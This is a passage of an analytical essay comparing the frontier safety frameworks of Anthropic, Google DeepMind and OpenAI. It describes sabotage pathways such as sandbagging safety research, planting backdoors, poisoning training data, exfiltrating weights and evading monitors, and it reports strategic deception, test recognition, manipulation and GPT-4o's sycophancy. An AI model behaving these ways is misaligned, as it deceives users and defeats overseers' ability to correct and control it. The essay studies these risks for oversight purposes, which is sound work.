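| Automated R&D | Fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams in fields such as AI, energy and weapons | No user (even one backed by a leading state), insider or model acting on its own is likely to cause a catastrophe with it | Very low |

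Anthropic's own plans are more limited. For non-novel weapons, it will keep its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (AI filters that block dangerous requests), vetting for users exempt from the classifiers, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. For novel weapons, it will extend these protections to more kinds of request. On misalignment, it mainly promises to report what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them.

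The February report covers only "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Anthropic wants the policy to focus on the dangers it prioritises most, and deals with other harms and legal duties in separate documents. It defines catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". This is a much higher bar than the one OpenAI sets for severe harm.

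Each Risk Report has to explain how Anthropic chose its threat models. For sabotage, Anthropic gives three reasons. The potential harm is in the range of the worst risks it worries about. The threat becomes plausible once models have roughly the abilities of Anthropic's own research scientists. Working on sabotage now also gives the company early practice with problems it expects to face later. This last reason is a good one for deciding what to work on first, though a score of likelihood times impact would not capture it.

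### How one threat raises the others

Anthropic's table includes a threshold for automated AI research partly because of its effect on the other risks. Anthropic writes that AI research alone could speed up progress until "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". Fault tree analysts would call this a common cause. OpenAI gives much the same reason for tracking self-improvement.

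Anthropic treats sabotage similarly, rating its severity by how much it would raise the chance of the catastrophes associated with automated R&D. If sabotage makes such a catastrophe 50% more likely, it counts as about half as bad as the original danger. A simple register would put a model that quietly falsifies a safety experiment near the bottom, like the weak monitoring in the earlier example of three harms, because the falsification causes no immediate harm.

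Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe with loss L has a 2% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 0.02L. If sabotage happened and raised that chance to 3%, it would add 0.01L, a 50% increase. But if the sabotage has only a 10% chance of happening, it adds 0.001L to the expected loss, a 5% increase. Anthropic judges the likelihood of sabotage separately and in words rather than numbers, so readers can follow the reasoning but cannot check the result.

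OpenAI put the closest equivalent, Undermining Safeguards, in its lower tier. Anthropic's method is better on this point because it counts the harm a failure leads to later.

### Sabotage, step by step

In the sabotage threat model, an AI model gains access because an AI company or a government relies on it to write large amounts of critical code, often with little human review. The model then tampers with systems or decisions. It might do so because it pursues dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. The damage makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance because a flawed safety result leads the company to trust a dangerous successor.

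In February Anthropic divided this into eight pathways:

1. holding back effort across many pieces of safety research;
2. sabotaging particular safety projects;
3. planting backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models;
4. poisoning the training data of future models;
5. escaping with its own weights and operating independently;
6. running a hidden copy of itself inside the company;
7. sabotaging research at other AI developers;
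8. manipulating decisions in major governments.

The evidence concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic argued that dangerous goals were unlikely to arise, based on its experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. It found no coherent dangerous goals in its alignment tests. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to have hidden such goals during testing, since the model was unreliable on complex tasks and could do little reasoning without writing it out. It also expected monitoring and security controls to catch some of any remaining harmful actions. Anthropic then assessed each pathway and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

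METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines a closely related document, Anthropic's separate sabotage report on the same model. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered stronger models and set out the argument as eight numbered claims, making it easier to see which matter most. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects all its behaviour. If a model did, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that such misalignment does not exist.

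Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, none of them conclusive: experience with earlier models, research on deliberately corrupted training, a review of how it trained the current models, and the alignment tests. Together they are stronger than any one of them, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a misaligned model would get past each of two checks one time in five. It would get past both one time in 25 if the checks are independent, but one time in five if both fail exactly when the model can tell that it is being tested. One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

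The August report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed several lapses, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in his AI newsletter. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, the grading system put pressure on the models' written reasoning during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good whether or not it is honest. This would weaken both the alignment tests and the monitoring, so it threatens several of Anthropic's claims.

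A different lapse affected the weapons case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic did not know this when it rated the risk from non-novel weapons in February, so its assessment relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later revised the rating for the worse. Anthropic reported the lapse, as its policy requires.

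### Cyberattack, the missing row

Version 3.4 sets no threshold for cyberattacks, although they are one of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories. The policy does not explain the omission, but the likely reason is that Anthropic does not consider a cyberattack catastrophic enough by itself. This fits the company's definition of catastrophic risk, since an attack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would count as severe for OpenAI but might not destabilise global systems.

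But concern about cyber ability led to Anthropic's most restrictive release of the spring. In April 2026 the company gave only selected defenders access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It judged the model too good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws for a general release. No threshold in the policy required this restriction. Five days before publishing its risk assessment of the model, however, Anthropic had clarified in the policy that it remains free to pause or take similar measures even where no rule requires them.

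Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Mythos Preview for misalignment. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The same skill is relevant to both loss of control of AI and attacks by humans. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Ritika Verma and Mariami Tkeshelashvili argue that policymakers should view Mythos as a loss-of-control problem, not solely as a tool for human attackers.

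Their argument is also relevant to the table. A model that can break into well-defended systems can more easily escape with its weights, plant backdoors or disable a monitor, all of which Anthropic includes in its sabotage threat model or tries to prevent. Anyone who stole the weights could also bypass the classifiers that guard against weapons. Even if cyberattacks are never catastrophic on their own, cyber ability makes other catastrophes more likely. Anthropic gave AI research a row in the table for this reason, and could have done the same for cyber ability.

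### What counts as double the rate of progress

Anthropic can declare the automated R&D threshold met in two ways. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which three things have to hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
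- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

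This is a much harder test than doubling researchers' productivity. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a real doubling of productivity would not double progress if researchers then had to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

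On 8 July 2026, a week before the August report's coverage ended, Anthropic clarified a harder case. If progress would have fallen to half its usual speed but AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would account for half of all progress. The threshold still would not be met, because nothing suggests that the pace will keep rising. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but less sense for sabotage, since a model's chances to interfere depend on how much of the research it does, whether or not overall progress is speeding up. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

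### METR's reviews and the November announcement

METR (2026) reviewed the automated R&D section of the February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk very low, and agreed with the rating but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later test results and the lack of any sign that the model was automating research.

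In August, Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also said it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

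1.97 is less than two, but a reader told only "less than two" would not guess how close Anthropic was to its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not.

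METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying the acceleration itself. A small team examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

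The main measure was an index that combines many benchmark results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

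METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, on a simple reading, progress without AI would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. These findings fit the second and third conditions of Anthropic's definition, so the doubling itself is the most borderline condition.

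*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the acceleration, but he was surprised that so many others were, including METR's own team.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

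A threshold that takes forecasts into account suits this danger well. Benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, because it could help other developers. In the prospectus, Anthropic does not say which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

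### What the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development with the help of AI, test its models' alignment systematically, and become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It will report on this work and submit the reports to outside review. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, well before November. In the prospectus that announced the determination, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

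Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the R&D threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise is likely to take effect soon. Anthropic would need good knowledge of its competitors' unreleased work, and neither promise covers a close race in which some companies are careless, which is perhaps the most dangerous case.

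The wording has another gap. These promises, and the policy's minimum requirement for outside review, apply to a model that crosses the threshold. But a company can also meet the threshold through a rate of progress, which isn't tied to any particular model, and Anthropic says it met the threshold this way. It could therefore claim to have met the threshold without having a highly capable model. That reading would be strained, since the policy describes the threshold and the definition of a highly capable model as meant to match, but Anthropic should settle the question in its next revision.

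### Better reasons, weaker promises

The old policy was less firm than it looked. Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and by February 2026 that decision was already a matter of opinion. A list of controls written in 2023 could also have been wrong for the models of 2026. The collective action argument also has merit, because if a careful company stops alone, its competitors may reach the same capabilities a few months later with worse safeguards.

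Still, a promise to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons to continue, and a competitive race constantly creates such reasons. Under version 3, the leaders of the company that benefits from going ahead also approve the argument for doing so. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, have to approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. In September the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was moving twice as fast. The policy allows Anthropic to speed up while calling for a slowdown, because it recommends that everyone slow down but doesn't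 commit Anthropic to doing so alone.

Outside review is the strongest point in the new policy's favour. METR got deep access before the policy's minimum requirement applied, and used it to correct Anthropic in public. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress ask to see the full report. The reviewers' independence has limits, however. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. METR expects better terms in future.

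Overall, version 3 explains the risks better but restrains the company less. An outsider can now find a weak premise in Anthropic's case, as METR did twice in 2026, but the policy has no rule that makes the company wait until it has fixed the premise.

### The four questions

Anthropic includes a risk if it is catastrophic, plausible and a priority. It does not require the risk to be well measured, which is why automated R&D is in the table despite years of trouble defining it. OpenAI's measurability criterion would make its inclusion harder to justify. Anthropic's high severity threshold, however, seems to exclude cyberattacks.

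It ranks the four threats only loosely, using ratings such as "low" and "very low" and no numbers. In February, novel weapons had the highest rating but the lightest safeguard, which was to keep monitoring what models could do. The ratings therefore do not show where Anthropic puts its effort, though the light safeguard may have been reasonable, since Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help with such weapons.

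Anthropic develops its causal pathways further than OpenAI does. It explains how automated research would speed up the other threats and how sabotage would make a later catastrophe more likely. It also divides sabotage into pathways and assesses each one separately. Anthropic's safeguards also overlap. In February it relied on alignment tests against both sabotage and the dangers of automated research, so if a model had behaved deceptively in those tests, both risk ratings would have been too low.

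The ranking's effect on decisions is the hardest to see. Because of the ranking, Anthropic has directed security projects, monitoring and outside review towards automated research. But the ranking was not the reason Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, and in the first days after 10 November the company announced no change to what it would train or release.

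## Google DeepMind's framework and the dispute over manipulation

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, published its first frontier safety framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) is dated 17 April 2026 and was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). It covers weapons and automated AI research, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents do. It also covers AI manipulating people, a risk that OpenAI once tracked and then removed.

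### Critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind divides the risks in its framework into four domains. Three concern misuse by people: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The fourth combines machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), where AI does the work of AI researchers, with misalignment. In each domain, the company looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and determines the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. It calls this set a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

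Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is "significant" but not severe. There are now five CCLs and two TCLs.

| Domain | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | TCL | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | No fixed level |
| CBRN | CCL | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
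| Cyber | CCL | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | CCL (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| ML R&D and misalignment | TCL, stealth and situational awareness | Understand its own situation and evade basic oversight so well that it might significantly undermine human control | No fixed level |
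| ML R&D and misalignment | CCL, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates (the model must already have done so) | 3 |
| ML R&D and misalignment | CCL, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research institute, on which higher levels protect model weights against stronger attackers. Google added level 2+, which extends level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

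The phrase "expected harm" brings likelihood into DeepMind's CCL definitions. OpenAI's five criteria for selecting dangers do not include probability, so DeepMind's CCLs come closer to what Kaplan and Garrick mean by risk. But DeepMind does not say how much harm counts as severe, whereas OpenAI gives figures for deaths and economic damage. In frontierrisk's review of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI pointed out that the two CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework never explains.

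### Misalignment after the merger

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, had separate CCLs for misalignment. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines them. At level 1, a model could evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind could not rule out that it would undermine human control. At level 2, it might do so even while people monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning.

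Version 3.1 drops level 2 and repeats the level 1 definition almost word for word, but as a TCL. The ability to evade basic oversight has therefore moved from the critical tier to the tracked one, although a loss of human control does not seem like a lesser harm.

The change also made the policy firmer in one respect. Under version 3.0, DeepMind called its misalignment levels exploratory and had no rule for deciding whether a model that reached them was acceptable. Google DeepMind now periodically assesses the risks of any model that reaches the TCL, including risks from its use inside Google, and must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if the remaining risk is too high. This is probably better than the earlier policy, which gave misalignment a higher label but imposed no such duty.

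Dropping level 2 is harder to defend. Level 2 marked the point where monitoring stops working, which would make every other risk worse, and OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests this point is no longer remote. DeepMind expects its ML R&D CCLs to cover severe misalignment, but those CCLs measure how much research a model can do or has sped up, not whether it can get past a monitor. The GovAI reviewer called the stealth TCL "notably vague" because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it, and said it was arguably the most important TCL to get right.

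### From identification to acceptance

DeepMind's process has five steps. The company first identifies risks from its own research, internal lists and outside work, and picks the domains where significant or severe harm seems most likely. It then tests the model with "early warning evaluations" built around specific scenarios. Each CCL has an alert threshold set slightly below it, to warn DeepMind that a model may cross the CCL before the next full assessment.

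The third step is to apply safeguards, and the fourth is to assess how much risk remains. For a model at a CCL, DeepMind also writes a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. The last step is to decide whether the model is acceptable. A model that has reached no CCL or TCL automatically counts as acceptable. Otherwise, DeepMind weighs how well the safeguards work and how severe related incidents have been. In the misuse domains, it also considers the scale of the release and what other public models can do.

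If a competitor's model is equally capable and poorly protected, DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI when it makes a similar adjustment, DeepMind does not have to announce this or stay more protective than the competitor.

The required safeguards also depend on where people will use the model. DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model outside the company. It requires safeguards for ML R&D and misalignment both before external release and before risky internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating research. Neither rule applies to further training. The only condition on continued development is adequate security, which DeepMind can meet by matching what other developers do for similar models. The framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level.

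### A partial ranking

The two tiers rank harms only within a domain. They place a significant weapons risk below a severe one, but DeepMind cannot use them to decide whether a model with critical cyber capabilities is more urgent than one with critical manipulation capabilities. Cyber and manipulation have no TCL, but DeepMind says it may add more TCLs as its threat modelling develops, so a missing TCL does not mean that a domain ranks low.

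Google DeepMind does compare domains, at least in part, when it sets security levels. It assigns level 4 to automated research, level 3 to accelerated research and level 2+ to all three kinds of misuse. It explains that someone who stole an automated researcher could soon reach abilities far beyond those in the other CCLs. It also describes ML R&D abilities as a "cross-cutting risk factor" for misuse, misalignment and wider disruption to society. Unlike in OpenAI's framework, this reasoning about a common cause leads to stricter protection.

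Still, these levels rank only the damage that stolen or altered weights could do, after allowing for how much security would hinder innovation. DeepMind recommends level 2+ for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, but for different reasons. Leaked weights that help with CBRN weapons could be very damaging, but the people they would help most are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal them. States might want a model that helps with cyberattacks, but defenders can automate too and society can adapt. Manipulation causes harm more slowly, and society has defences against it.

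The recommendations are conditional. DeepMind says level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", and that its security recommendations would have little social value if other developers ignored them. Anthropic makes the same collective action argument, which leaves DeepMind free to apply less security than it recommends.

### How Gemini models fared

DeepMind's November 2025 assessment of Gemini 3 Pro shows the method in detail. It followed version 3.0 of the framework, which already had the five CCLs in the table.

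For cyber risk, DeepMind began with more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. It divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, and asked specialists what each phase had cost and how much AI could reduce that cost. It then tested the skills an attacker would need. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold. On 13 newer challenges that simulated complete attacks, it solved none from start to finish. DeepMind concluded that the model was below the cyber CCL but kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

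The weapons result depended partly on how DeepMind assessed the risk. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CBRN alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well on the biology benchmarks DeepMind discusses, but it did not reach the threshold because version 3.0 of the framework had shifted the assessment from capability alone towards likely harm in the real world. The new measure may well be better, but a reader who saw only the two results would think the newer model less capable.

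On misalignment, the model passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth. Outside testers found that it had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth, an argument that weakens as models become more capable.

DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL and was acceptable to release. It cleared two later models by comparing them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) both rely on tests of that model. DeepMind ran extra tests only for cyber, where earlier models had passed the alert threshold.

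The framework allows this shortcut when a new model shows no important gain in capability. DeepMind found no material increase in any of the framework's domains for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but that judgement is open to question. The model scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was probably still far from automating a research team, but neither model's card gives a result for the TCLs, which DeepMind introduced two months after it released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

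DeepMind did assess the TCLs for its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. Google at first withheld it from the general public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September. Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that everyone could use it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, though AI had begun to automate parts of it. The report has about eleven pages on whether Argon reached the manipulation CCL, more than on the CBRN and cyber CCLs combined. But its tests of safeguards against misuse cover only cyber and CBRN.

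### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and did not keep it even as a Research Category.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI said that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for showing where online content comes from. It also forbids using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. OpenAI added that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm.

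Mowshowitz concludes that the only one of OpenAI's five criteria persuasion could have failed is the last, which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. He agrees that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out, but he objects that persuasion can prevent the remedy. People whom an AI has persuaded may no longer want to undo the result, and an AI at the old Critical level could presumably convince its overseers that it was not at that level. He also doubts that labelling content or passing laws would help against such a system.

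The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. OpenAI describes misleading content and influence campaigns, which societies have some experience responding to, while Mowshowitz describes an AI much more persuasive than any shown to exist. His argument is a good reason to study persuasion further as a Research Category, but it does not prove that persuasion belonged alongside biological weapons.

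### Why DeepMind added manipulation

Five months later, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a CCL for harmful manipulation. They said that it built on DeepMind's research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that DeepMind would keep working on ways to measure the risk. In a March 2026 post about a later study, Google DeepMind (2026) added that as AI becomes part of everyday life, people need to know that nobody can misuse it to manipulate them harmfully. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers names it as a risk they must assess.

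OpenAI and DeepMind both think that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that much of the defence has to come from society. OpenAI treats these as reasons to leave manipulation out of its framework. DeepMind still tests models for the ability to manipulate, but it sees the same points as reasons not to spend heavily on protecting a manipulative model's weights.

DeepMind's threat model separates two kinds of harm. A process harm occurs when a model bypasses someone's ability to reason, whatever happens next. An outcome harm is the damage that follows, such as financial loss, injury or the weakening of democracy. The framework counts only outcome harms. This keeps it focused on severe harm but also means a model could manipulate people constantly without approaching the CCL, if no large, identifiable damage followed.

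Critics can also ask whether a capability threshold changes how Gemini behaves. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research group FAR.AI, examines whether models will try to persuade people when asked. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. In the group's later tests, GPT and Claude models had improved, but Gemini models had become more willing to attempt this kind of persuasion, even though Google DeepMind was the company that had put manipulation in its framework.

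### What DeepMind's experiment found

DeepMind's own evidence comes from a study of 610 people in Britain. In the study, 421 participants talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques, while the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether participants would donate to a cause or sign a petition. On most measures, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had a larger effect than the flashcards. Google DeepMind found no significant difference between the two models and said that the results were not near its alert thresholds.

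Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when instructed only to help someone make a decision. DeepMind saw no sign that this made it more effective, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference between the two models.

Flashcards are also a weak baseline. Without AI, a political campaign or a fraudster would hire people, so skilled human persuaders would be a better comparison. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* cites growing evidence that language models can persuade as well as people, or better, in many domains. It warns that the models' low cost could let terrorist groups or political actors manipulate people on a large scale.

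The results were not near the thresholds, which fits OpenAI's view that persuasion does not belong among severe harms. But a single conversation measurably changed people, so persuasion is not always slow.

The number of people affected also matters. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million regular users gradually shifts each of them by 1 point on a 100-point scale of opinion, while one open argument shifts a person by 20 points. Producing the same total shift through open argument would require reaching 5 million people willing to listen. A company that controls a popular chatbot could reach its users without a campaign. However, so small a shift might not last or ever amount to severe harm.

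### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing version 2 of its framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its automated tests and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model. Afterwards it promised to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release.

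The speed of the withdrawal supports OpenAI's view that such harms are remediable. The withdrawal also shows that a company can act on a risk that its frontier framework leaves out. But OpenAI could correct the problem quickly because it was so obvious that users were soon mocking the model's replies in public. A milder version might have stayed in place for months, especially since people tend to rate flattery highly and those ratings contributed to the problem.

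DeepMind's manipulation CCL would probably have missed the update as well. The CCL covers deliberate misuse, and nobody had set out to manipulate anyone. The problem came from how OpenAI trained the model, not from a new ability. DeepMind does measure how often its models use manipulative techniques unprompted, which could reveal a similar problem, but it decides whether a model has reached the CCL mainly by testing how effective the manipulation is.

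### Sudden harm and slow harm

A fraud campaign that empties thousands of bank accounts in a week, or a false alarm that starts a bank run, would cause sudden mass harm. Investigators could count the victims, add up the losses and compare the total with a threshold, so a severity filter works well in these cases. However, neither company has shown that current models can persuade people into harm on that scale.

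Slow harm consists of many changes, each too small to pass any threshold. For example, one person becomes a little more dependent on a chatbot that always agrees, and another loses a little trust in a reliable source. Their total effect across hundreds of millions of people and several years might be severe, but a severity filter catches it only if someone adds up the changes and compares the result with what would have happened without AI.

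OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no time limit and could in principle include slow harms, but its criterion on instantaneous or irremediable harm excludes them. DeepMind has no such criterion, and its definition refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model", which could cover years of use. However, its study of Gemini 3 Pro measured people before and after a single conversation, so it could detect only fast manipulation. Detecting slow manipulation would take a study that follows the same people for weeks or months.

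OpenAI's criterion would be better if it depended on whether anyone is likely to notice the harm while they can still undo it. Under this test, the GPT-4o update would stay out of the framework because its faults were visible, but subtle manipulation by a trusted assistant would at least merit study. DeepMind's decision to keep manipulation as an exploratory risk therefore seems sounder than OpenAI's decision to remove it, though the evidence so far does not justify treating it as urgently as biological weapons.

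### The four questions

DeepMind includes a domain in its framework when its early research suggests that significant or severe risks are most likely to arise there. It does not require the risk to be easy to measure or quick to cause harm, so it can include an uncertain case such as manipulation. But it does not name the domains it considered and rejected, so outsiders have less to dispute than they do in OpenAI's published criteria.

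In the CBRN domain, DeepMind uses estimates of harm to decide which scenarios to prioritise, though it calls the estimates highly uncertain. It makes no such estimates for ML R&D because it has no historical data. DeepMind therefore relies most on judgement in ML R&D, the domain that gets the strictest security.

DeepMind describes causal pathways in most detail for cyber, where it follows real attacks phase by phase. For ML R&D, it describes four dangers: wider access to dangerous AI, dependence on untrusted systems, instability between states, and progress too fast for institutions to manage. For misalignment, it expects a model to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. It recognises that ML R&D abilities affect several other risks, but it does not connect manipulation to the other risks. For instance, it does not consider that a manipulative model might win over the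 staff who oversee it, as Mowshowitz fears.

The effect on decisions is clearest for cyber. After a model passed the alert threshold there, DeepMind ran extra tests on later models, even when it skipped them in other domains. DeepMind also strengthened its cyber and CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3.6 Flash. For manipulation, the main visible result so far has been more testing.

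## The MIT AI Risk Repository, a list built for completeness

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each chose a few risks for their frameworks, while the MIT AI Risk Repository is meant to include every AI risk. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built this public database, which held 1,725 entries by March 2026. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, since updated) explains how they built it.

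### How the researchers collected the risks

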